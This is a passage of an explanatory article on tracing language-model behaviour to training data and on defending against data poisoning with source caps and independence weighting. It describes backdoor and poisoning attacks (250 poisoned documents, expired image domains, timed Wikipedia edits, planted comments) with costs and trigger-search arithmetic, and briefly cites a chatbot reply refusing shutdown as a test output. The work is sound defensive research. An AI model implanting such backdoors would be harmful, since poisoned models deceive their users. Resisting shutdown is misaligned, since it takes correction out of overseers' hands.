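effect of removing z ≈ (1/N) × ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

where θ stands for the trained model's parameters. The factors, from right to left, are:

- ∇L(z, θ) is the slope of the model's error on z with respect to each parameter. It is large if the model still predicts z badly and close to zero if it predicts z almost perfectly.
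- H is the curvature of the average training error. Multiplying by its inverse makes the estimated shift large in directions where the rest of the data hardly constrains the parameters, and small where many other examples do.
- ∇f(θ) is the slope of the measured output, which converts the shift in the parameters into a change in f.
- 1/N is the weight of one item among N.

The item's share of the data, 1/N, is only one of the four factors. The others can make its effect large even when that share is tiny, as leverage does in least squares.

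The formula holds if training has reached a single lowest point of the error. Neural networks usually have many equally good solutions, and developers stop training before reaching any of them. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) therefore interpret their estimates as approximating what would happen if someone adjusted the finished model slightly to fit one example better, while penalising changes to its other predictions and its parameters. This is more like a little extra training than retraining without the example.

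### From 52 billion parameters to better accuracy

H has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with 52 billion parameters it would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Grosse and colleagues handled models of this size with an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and replaces each layer's part of H with two much smaller matrices that are easy to invert. One matrix describes the signals entering the layer, and the other describes the slopes at its output. EK-FAC then corrects the estimated curvature along each of the directions these matrices define.

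They still had to compute the slope of the error for every training sequence they considered, so they could search only a fraction of the pretraining data. One of their test outputs was a chatbot's reply that it did not consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the highest-scoring sequences merely shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". In the largest model, the highest-scoring sequence was a science fiction scene in which a ship's computer called Hal pleads with its crew to stay. Across their test outputs, influence was spread over many sequences instead of a few.

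To check such estimates, researchers remove random subsets of the data, retrain, and calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. Ilyas and Engstrom report a correlation of 0.97 for a 2-billion-parameter model after removing 1% of its fine-tuning data, while older methods did no better than guessing. Their method differentiates through every training step instead of approximating H at the end. Each output they examine takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and the predictions get worse when they remove more data, such as 20%.

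Methods that need less computation have a mixed record. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings. One reason they give is that a change in a model's parameters doesn't necessarily mean a change in its behaviour.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found that two methods for tracing a model's output to its training data became less accurate when many documents stated the same fact. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each one. When a single document stated each fact, TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. When 50 documents stated each fact, fewer than 10% of the 50 documents TRAK ranked highest were correct. On the same measures, EK-FAC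 fell from 70% to 45%.

The usual training error has a slope proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. If p is 0.99, this factor cuts the token's score to a hundredth. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, and several methods then found nearly all the right documents for the simpler type of fact. On an outside benchmark, deleting the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retraining reduced the model's factual accuracy by 40% with the change, compared with 8% without it.

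The scores can also be high for related material instead of the item that taught the behaviour. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of small models, one on all the text and one without the sentences that had a chosen property, such as a grammatical construction. They checked whether the high-scoring sentences were among those removed. On average the high-scoring sentences were relevant, but they did not always have the property.

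### Matching text is faster but is not attribution

OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of an OLMo model's training data for passages that match the model's answer word for word. This takes about 4.5 seconds per answer (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025). The search is fast because the tool uses an index that lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that follows it, so it can find a phrase the way a reader finds a word in a dictionary.

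Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents OLMoTrace finds as causes of the answer. A model may have learned a common sentence from thousands of other pages, or a fact from a page that words it differently. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a similar failure with copied code. Renaming the variables often stopped OLMoTrace from ranking the true source first for longer passages.

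An auditor can still use an index like this to count documents. If 300 documents mention an obscure village and one person wrote 250 of them, that person's local share is 83%. That is a reason to test their actual effect on the trained model, which could be larger or smaller than the share suggests.

### Adding up one contributor's scores

The standard way to score a contributor is to add the scores of their items. This assumes that each item acts independently, so the total can be badly wrong when items interact.

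Suppose a model fits one number to a topic by least squares. The contributor's k items are labeled 1 and other people's c items are labeled 0, so the model outputs the contributor's local share, w = k/(k + c). Removing the contributor's items lowers the output from w to 0. (If nobody else has written about the topic, assume the model outputs 0 by default.) In the influence formula, each of the contributor's items has a slope of w − 1 and the curvature is 1, so the k scores add up to −w(1 − w).

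| Contributor's items | Other people's items | Actual fall in the output | Fall predicted by adding scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 10,000 | 2.4 points | 2.4 points |
| 250 | 250 | 50 points | 25 points |
| 250 | 50 | 83 points | 14 points |
| 250 | 0 | 100 points | 0 points |

The sum is accurate when the contributor has little influence and useless when they have complete control. In the last row, the model already fits the contributor's items perfectly, so the slope of its error on them is zero. In language models, the factor 1 − p likewise brings the slope toward zero as p approaches 1.

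Heo and colleagues add a term for each pair of items in the group, which depends on how similarly the two items affect the measured output. On six combinations of small models and datasets, this tracked the results of actual retraining much better than the simple sum did. The added term would not correct the error in the table above, because it accounts for curvature in f, while that error comes from estimating the shift in the parameter by addition.

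Even exact retraining can misjudge who caused a backdoor, because poisoned documents work only in sufficient numbers. Suppose that an attack needs 200 documents. If one contributor supplies 250, removing any single document changes nothing, so each document's measured influence is zero, even though removing all 250 removes the backdoor. If two contributors supply 250 each, removing either contributor's documents changes nothing, so neither contributor appears responsible. If they supply 120 each, removing either contributor's documents removes the backdoor, so each appears fully responsible. The clean number lists that brought out a hidden German habit in fine-tuning would appear responsible in the same way, though their author did nothing wrong.

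The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this by averaging a contributor's effect over every order in which the contributors could join. It would assign each contributor half of the backdoor in both two-person cases. However, an exact calculation needs a model for every possible group of contributors, and 20 contributors can form more than a million groups.

*Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) reports that choosing training examples by their individual influence scores can miss the group whose removal changes the output most. An auditor should therefore test relevant groups, such as all the documents from one source, instead of relying on a list of the highest-scoring examples.

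### Auditing the people who rate answers

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to preference data. The researchers trained a reward model on 15,000 comparisons after flipping some labels to imitate careless raters. In one version, 984 labels (6.56%) wrongly favoured the longer answer, and in the other, about 625 (4.17%) wrongly favoured the more flattering one.

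They also collected a small validation set of trusted comparisons, such as pairs in which the better answer was short. Here f is the reward model's error on that set, so a label scores badly if it increases that error. When one flipped label and one other label were drawn at random, the flipped one scored worse 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery. Guessing would give 50%, and the other scoring methods they tried reached about 60%.

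They then looked for wrong labels in the original data. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 worst-scoring labels to be wrong, 38 to be correct, and the rest to be ties. Of 100 labels chosen at random, they judged 13 to be wrong. A developer could use the scores to decide which labels to check by hand, but reversing the 100 worst-scoring labels without checking them would spoil nearly as many as it fixed.

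In a simulation of two raters, an expert, Alice, labelled 432 pairs and a less skilled rater, Bob, labelled 8,218. Each rater judged answers by a weighted sum of four qualities, including correctness and verbosity, but Bob's weights were poor. Adjusting his weights according to the influence scores raised his agreement with Alice by 15.8%. Real raters might not adjust their weights so precisely, and might disagree about how correct an answer is.

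Min and colleagues scored individual labels. An earlier study, *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019), grouped examples by crowdworker and found that the predicted effects of removing groups correlated with the actual effects. In another test, each group contained the examples labelled by one automatic rule. A rule's influence correlated with the number of examples it labelled, roughly as the proportional view predicts, but not with its accuracy. A high influence score therefore doesn't show that a source is bad.

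The result of such an audit depends largely on the validation set. Fifty comparisons were enough, but taking them from a different dataset reduced the 80% figure for length to 62%. If the trusted comparisons reflect majority opinion, sincere members of a minority will look like harmful raters. In the example of the twelve members of a religious movement, an audit could show that they changed the reward model's scores for answers about their movement, but not whether they had exaggerated or whether the chatbot's answers had changed.

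### The missing question

Suppose a contributor's 250 documents implant a backdoor. An auditor who can train the model both with and without them tests each version on 1,000 ordinary prompts and measures how often it gives a certain harmful answer. These numbers are invented, but in models like Khilar's the attack nearly always succeeds, while accuracy on prompts without the trigger stays at about 88%.

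| Prompts | Harmful answers with the documents | Without them | Contributor's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ordinary prompts | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.01 points |
| 1 prompt with the trigger | 99% | 0.01% | 99 points |

An auditor who tests only ordinary prompts will conclude that the contributor has almost no influence, which is correct for those prompts. If none of the 1,000 prompts produces the harmful answer, the auditor can be 95% confident that it appears on fewer than about 0.3% of similar prompts. Testing more prompts of the same kind lowers that limit but gives no information about prompts with the trigger.

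Even if the trigger were on the list, the average influence over all 1,001 prompts would be only 0.11 points. An honest contributor who moved every answer by 0.1 points would have almost the same average. An auditor should therefore report the largest influence as well as the average.

An auditor can find a trigger by guessing only if it is very short. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 possible one-token triggers but 125 trillion three-token triggers. Testing all the three-token triggers at a million per second would take about four years. The auditor would also have to recognise the implanted behaviour, which may not be obviously harmful.

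Once someone has found a prompt that sets off the backdoor, attribution can help find the source. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, fine-tuned three models whose backdoors worked on more than 99% of triggered prompts, then ranked the training data by its influence on the bad answers. With existing methods, only 3% to 10% of the top 100 items were poisoned, roughly what picking at random would give. Their own method compares each training item with the bad prompt, using both the model's internal state and the direction in which the answer pulls that state. At least 99.9% of its top 100 were poisoned. The method measures similarity, not the effect of removing an item, so it can identify likely poisoned items but not how much each one mattered.

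An auditor examining one contributor can also take test prompts from that contributor's documents. If those documents implanted a trigger, they probably contain it. The auditor could cut each document off at several points, have both models continue the text, and look for large differences. Five cuts in each of 250 documents would give 1,250 prompts. This would probably expose the gibberish backdoor, but it could miss one learned from examples that don't display the behaviour, such as the lists of numbers that taught a model to answer in German.

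### What an audit costs and who could run it

Audits are most useful when the auditor knows which topics to ask about. To find out who influenced a chatbot's answers about a particular medicine, a developer could write 100 questions about it, count how many of the training documents on it each contributor wrote, and estimate how much each document influenced the answers. The developer could then check the estimates by retraining the model without the two or three most influential sources.

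Retraining takes much less compute in fine-tuning than in pretraining. If 50 contractors wrote 5,000 demonstrations, leaving out each contractor in turn with five random seeds takes 255 short fine-tuning runs, including five on the full data. In pretraining, leaving out one source means training the whole model again, so only estimates are practical for a large model. Even research on small models takes a lot of compute. Yu and colleagues used about 2,400 GPU hours for their main set of estimates, and *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) reports about 5,700 GPU hours for checking attributions by retraining.

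Preference data takes less compute to audit. Min and colleagues processed 100,000 comparisons in about 11 hours, after which each new set of influence scores took about a minute and a half. They compressed the stored information for each comparison from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes, which reduces the total from 16 terabytes to about 26 gigabytes.

*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) presents a free, open-source library that includes MAGIC and two other leading methods. An auditor also needs the model's parameters, its training data and a record of who supplied each item, which are harder to get. Outsiders can obtain the parameters and training data for open models such as OLMo, but for most commercial chatbots only the developer has them.

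Whoever runs the audit also chooses the method, and different methods can give different answers. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make about a source's influence. A developer with a commercial reason to play down one supplier's data could do this without falsifying anything. Choosing a method this way would be harder if everyone agreed on the questions and the method before seeing the scores, or if an outsider chose which results to check by retraining.

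## Capping sources and weighting them by independence

An audit measures a contributor's influence after training. A developer can also limit that influence before training, either by capping how much one contributor or source may supply (a contributor cap) or by giving less weight to sources that depend on one another.

If an attack needs a roughly fixed number of documents, a cap has to limit the number of documents from each source and not their share of the dataset, because a percentage cap allows more documents in proportion to the dataset's size. A cap of 0.1% on a dataset of 100 million documents allows each source 100,000 documents, 400 times the 250 that implanted a backdoor in pretraining.

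### Limits for each topic

A limit on a source's total number of documents still leaves rare topics exposed. Suppose a source may supply at most m documents on any one topic, and other people have written c documents on it. The source's share of that topic is then at most m/(m + c). With m = 10 and c = 50, that is 17%, whereas a source that supplied 250 documents without the limit would have 83%. But if nobody else has written about the topic, the source's share is 100% whatever the limit.

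A developer could instead cap each source's share of the documents on a topic, say at 10%. A source could then supply at most one-ninth as many documents as all the others combined: 1,000 on a topic where others have written 9,000, five where they have written 50, and none where it is the only source. The rule therefore removes every topic that has a single source, and the model loses the rare knowledge that, by Feldman's argument, it needs.

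Neither rule catches a backdoor's trigger unless the developer treats every rare phrase as a separate topic. A phrase that appears in only one source's documents could be a trigger or the name of a small village.

### The price of another identity

Most web documents have no verified author, so the obvious unit for a cap is the domain, such as example.com. If a developer accepts at most ten documents per domain, an attacker who needs 250 documents needs 25 domains. The table uses an illustrative price of $10 a year per domain.

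| Documents allowed per domain | Domains needed for 250 documents | Cost to the attacker | What an honest site with 250 pages keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | $30 | 40% |
| 10 | 25 | $250 | 4% |
| 1 | 250 | $2,500 | 0.4% |

How well a cap works therefore depends on how much another identity costs. Tightening it from 100 documents per source to one costs the attacker about $2,500 but excludes nearly everything the honest site wrote.

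Registering a domain is not enough to get its pages into a dataset, so doing that costs more than the registration fee. Many datasets start from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that publishes copies of billions of web pages. Common Crawl engineer Sebastian Nagel wrote, in a reply to Player One (2018) in *New to Common Crawl*, that the crawler is unlikely to include low-ranking domains and excludes about 350,000 known spam domains.

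A domain's rank depends on a score, which is the sum, over all other domains, of 1 divided by the number of links on the shortest path between them. If a hundred spam sites link to one another and nobody else links to them, they can add at most about 100 to each other's scores. A site two links away from a million others gains 500,000. Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* describes this measure as harder to manipulate than PageRank, Google's original link-based score. A new domain that nobody links to may therefore contribute few pages or none. An attacker can avoid that problem by buying a domain that other sites already link to.

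### A domain name does not fix who wrote the text

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. If a domain on the list has expired, anyone can buy it and serve different pictures to everyone who downloads the dataset later. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines this attack.

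Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images. On the day another dataset, COYO-700M, came out, expired domains costing less than $1,000 in total hosted 0.1% of its images, because collecting the list had taken nearly a year. To find out whether people still downloaded the images in these datasets, they bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets, served no images and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned.

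They also simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the data, made a model misclassify a chosen picture about 60% of the time, even though they could not change the captions. They looked for signs of real attacks in two datasets and found none.

A cap would have made this attack more expensive. The $60 bought about 40,000 images, so each domain must have hosted thousands. With a cap of ten images per domain and a price of $10 per domain, $60 would buy only 60 images, and 1,000 images would cost about $1,000.

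Carlini and colleagues' second attack doesn't require the attacker to control a domain. Wikipedia regularly publishes a copy of all its articles, and developers train on that copy. Editors normally undo vandalism quickly, but a bad edit made shortly before the copying stays in the copy. Carlini and colleagues estimated from public records that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia, without accounting for defences such as blocking the attacker's accounts. For other languages the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and it was higher than for English in 63% of them. A cap on wikipedia.org would not distinguish the attacker's edits from honest ones, because they all come from the same domain.

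Since then, six of the ten datasets have published a cryptographic hash for each image, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if the file changes. Carlini and colleagues also added a check for these hashes to the most popular download program. But three datasets released after the first version of their paper have no hashes. The check also rejects images with harmless changes. A 2018 collection had 3.3 million images, of which 2.9 million were still online in 2023 but only 1.1 million matched the original files. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which sums up a US government research programme on backdoors, still describes expired domains as a practical way into training data.

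Text datasets usually store the text itself, so someone who buys a domain cannot alter what an earlier crawl saved. They can still publish new pages for the next crawl, on a domain that other sites link to because of someone else's work.

An attacker who leaves one comment on each of many sites never reaches a per-domain limit, because each comment is counted as the site owner's text. Graf and colleagues detected comment sections on 3.4% of the 181,857 pages they scanned. They suggest that developers strip comments before training, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and compare crawls of the same page to see what visitors have added.

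### How many independent sources there are

Twenty-five domains with one owner should count as one source. Developers already do a crude version of this when they remove near-duplicates, which reduces 250 copies of a page to one. But removing near-duplicates does little against documents that differ in most of their text. Graf and colleagues found that removing duplicate documents did not affect how many planted comments remained, probably because each comment was on a different page. The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments also had different beginnings and gibberish.

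A more general method estimates how strongly sources depend on each other. Suppose k sources each report a number, their errors all have variance σ², and any two errors have correlation r. The variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

The average of n independent sources has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

| Sources | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
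|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 25 | 25 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 250 | 250 | 9.7 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

The effective number of sources never exceeds 1/r, however many sources there are. If a developer gave a group of sources the total weight of n documents instead of k, an attacker could not gain much by adding domains. At r = 0.1, increasing the number of domains from 25 to 250 raises the effective number only from 7.4 to 9.7.

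Weighting sources by independence would work well against the Pravda network. A cap of ten documents per site would still admit 1,500 documents from its roughly 150 sites, but if the correlation between those sites were 0.9, weighting would count them as 1.1 sources. To measure that correlation, the developer would have to recognise the same story in dozens of languages.

The correlation r is hard to estimate. It must be the correlation between sources' errors, not their statements, because honest sources also agree when they are all correct. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) describes the usual solution as looking for shared mistakes. For example, two sites that give the same wrong date probably copied it. The survey adds that this method fails when sites copy from a good source, because they then share few mistakes. *Data Fusion* (2015) gives an example of five sources in which two copied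 from a third, so only three had collected their own data.

An attacker can also make domains look independent by filling them with unrelated text in different styles. The value of r would then be close to zero across everything the sites publish, even though it would be close to one on the planted claim alone. But r would also be close to one for several local newspapers that correctly report a fact nobody else has covered. The developer has to know which claims are false to tell these cases apart.

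### Scoring claims by who supports them

In *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google tried to use the web itself to estimate which claims are false. They used 16 programs to extract 2.8 billion simple claims, such as a person's nationality, from more than two billion pages. Their method starts with a guess about each source's accuracy and uses it to estimate which claims are true. It then re-estimates each source's accuracy from those results and repeats.

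The method starts by assuming that each source is right 80% of the time and that every question has ten possible wrong answers. A source that states an answer then multiplies the odds of that answer, against any one alternative, by

0.8 / (0.2 / 10) = 40

If three sites give the wrong birthplace for someone and two give the right one, the odds are 40 to 1 in favour of the wrong birthplace. If one person wrote all three wrong pages and the method counts them once, the odds are 40 to 1 in favour of the right one. This correction requires recognising the copies, but Dong and colleagues' method treats sources as independent, and they describe detecting copying among billions of sources as an open problem.

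Reviewers judged 85 of 100 randomly chosen sites with trust scores above 0.9 to be trustworthy, but only 20 of the 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, and all 15 were in the bottom half for trust. A developer who allots space by links alone would give little of it to many accurate small sites.

An attacker could earn a good accuracy score by copying thousands of correct facts and adding one falsehood. *AuthRank* (2025), which scores computer security documents by who cites them, reports that an earlier scoring method gave false claims high authority when they appeared among many true ones.

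*AuthRank* and *MIRAGE* (2026) both apply such scores to retrieval, when a chatbot chooses which documents to rely on. *MIRAGE* scores a claim mainly by the logarithm of 1 plus the number of independent supporters. One supporter gives 0.69, three give 1.39 and 25 give 3.26. The reputation of the domain can change the score by at most 0.35, so 25 fake sites that pass as independent would easily outscore three reputable ones.

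As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a training dataset that weights documents by independent support. Carlini and colleagues suggested a similar approach, trusting a captioned image only if it appears on many websites, but left the details to future work. One obstacle is that much training text contains no simple claim that a program can extract. Dong and colleagues' programs found only a single fact on each of more than a billion pages. A backdoor that produces gibberish involves no claim to score.

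### What dataset builders do now

Common Crawl limits how many pages it takes from each domain. According to the discussion thread *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*, the crawler ranks candidate pages and takes the highest-scoring ones from each domain until it reaches that domain's limit. When Allison (2024) asked in *URL seeds?* how the crawl begins, Nagel answered that each domain gets a quota based on its link rank.

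These limits apply to each crawl separately, so a developer who combines crawls can collect more pages from a domain than the limit for one crawl. Common Crawl (2026) explains that its crawler returns less and less often to pages that rarely change, which leaves room for new ones. If the limit were ten new pages per domain in each crawl, 25 combined crawls could contain 250 pages from one domain.

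Developers who work with these crawls mostly balance subjects rather than websites. *Organize the Web* (2025) sorts the pages in a 200-billion-token sample into 24 topics, such as science, and 24 formats, such as news. It rejects sorting by web domain because there are too many domains. About 18,500 had more than 1,000 documents each, and 14.7 million had fewer. A cap of 1,000 documents per domain would therefore affect about one domain in 800, and would still let a single domain supply 250 documents.

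Developers then choose mixture weights, which set how much of the training data comes from each group. *LinMix* (2026) tunes these weights to improve benchmark scores, but caps each group's share so that no passage appears twice in the final training run. The cap also helps against poisoning, because a poisoned document that the model sees five times might have as much influence as several that it sees once.

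Other weights increase the influence of whoever writes for a favoured source. *ESLM* (2025) compares two mixtures of the same seven sources, in which Wikipedia makes up 14% of the data under equal weights and 23% under an automatic method called DoReMi. Quality filters have similar effects. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) found that the filter from the DCLM dataset project sharply increased the share of question-and-answer sites such as Stack Exchange and Reddit, where anyone can post.

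Some builders do cut a dominant source, but they do it for variety. *HUKUKBERT* (2026) describes a collection of Turkish legal texts in which one appeal court's decisions filled 14.48 of 24.6 gigabytes. The builders cut them to 3.51 gigabytes so that the model would not learn mainly the style of court rulings. The court's share fell from 59% to about 19%, which would still leave room for far more than 250 documents.

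### What caps cost

A cap removes the most text from subjects that one good source covers in depth. *Data Scout* (2026) found much specialist material deep in websites that Common Crawl only partly explores. By choosing productive parts of sites and crawling them thoroughly, it collected text that was 70 times as relevant as a general web sample for mathematics and 82 times as relevant for astronomy. This is nearly the opposite of a cap, because one decision admits a whole subdomain, such as the mathematics section of a university's site, and anyone who can publish there could then supply as many documents as they like.

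Small languages would lose even more. *FineWeb2* (2025) contains 1,868 combinations of language and script, and in 70% of them more than half of the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia websites. Suppose a language has 1,000 documents, and 600 come from two such sites. A cap of ten documents per domain would leave at most 420. Weighting by independence could reduce the language's data further, because translations of the Bible all repeat one text, and the few people who write online in a small language often write for the same websites.

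But small languages also need the most protection. Graf and colleagues point out that an attacker can more easily supply a large share of the text available in such a language, and Carlini and colleagues found that most non-English Wikipedias were easier to poison than the English one. A developer could set higher caps for small languages and have speakers check the main sources by hand, which is feasible when there are few of them.

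Giving subjects equal weight can also make a model worse. *AfriScience-MT* (2026) fine-tuned translation models on 5,792 sentences of scientific text from 11 fields. Equal weighting helped only a few of the smallest fields and made translation worse in the larger ones. The largest drop was 8.3 points, for English to Hausa, on a score that measures overlap with a reference translation. Caps on sources would shift data away from large contributors in the same way, although this study weighted fields rather than websites.

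### Which attacks a limit would have stopped

The table shows how a cap of ten items per source and weighting by independence would affect attacks from the research. In the pretraining experiments, researchers put the documents directly into the data, so the first two rows assume an attacker published them on websites.

| Attack | Cap of ten per source | Weighting by independence | More direct defence |
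|---|---|---|---|
| 250 poisoned documents on one domain | Stops it | Stops it if all documents from one domain count together | – |
| 250 poisoned documents on 25 domains | Does not stop it | Stops it only if the developer links the domains | Verifying who owns each site |
| 1,000 images on expired domains | Raises the cost to 100 domains | Little effect, because the old sites have separate histories | Checking hashes |
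| Timed edits to Wikipedia | Stops it only by discarding nearly all of Wikipedia | Little effect | Waiting before making the copy |
| Comments on other people's pages | Does not stop it | Helps if the comments resemble each other | Removing comments |
| 200 votes from one chatbot user | Stops it unless the user opens 20 accounts | Helps if the votes resemble each other | Verifying accounts |

Waiting works for Wikipedia because its editors undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, according to estimates by Carlini and colleagues.

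Caps are more practical in fine-tuning, where the developer pays contributors and can check who they are. The lowest threshold in the fine-tuning experiments was about 15 poisoned examples, so a cap of ten demonstrations per person would keep any one contractor below it. A dataset of 5,000 demonstrations would then need at least 500 contractors instead of 50, and two working together could still supply 20 poisoned examples.

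For preference data, a cap on ratings per person does nothing about a group of real people who agree with each other. If twelve members of a small religious movement each rated 20 comparisons, they would all pass a cap of 20 or more. Weighting by independence would reduce their influence, even if every rating was sincere. If their ratings had a correlation of 0.5, the twelve would together count as about 1.8 people, and each member's vote would have about 15% of the weight of an ordinary vote.
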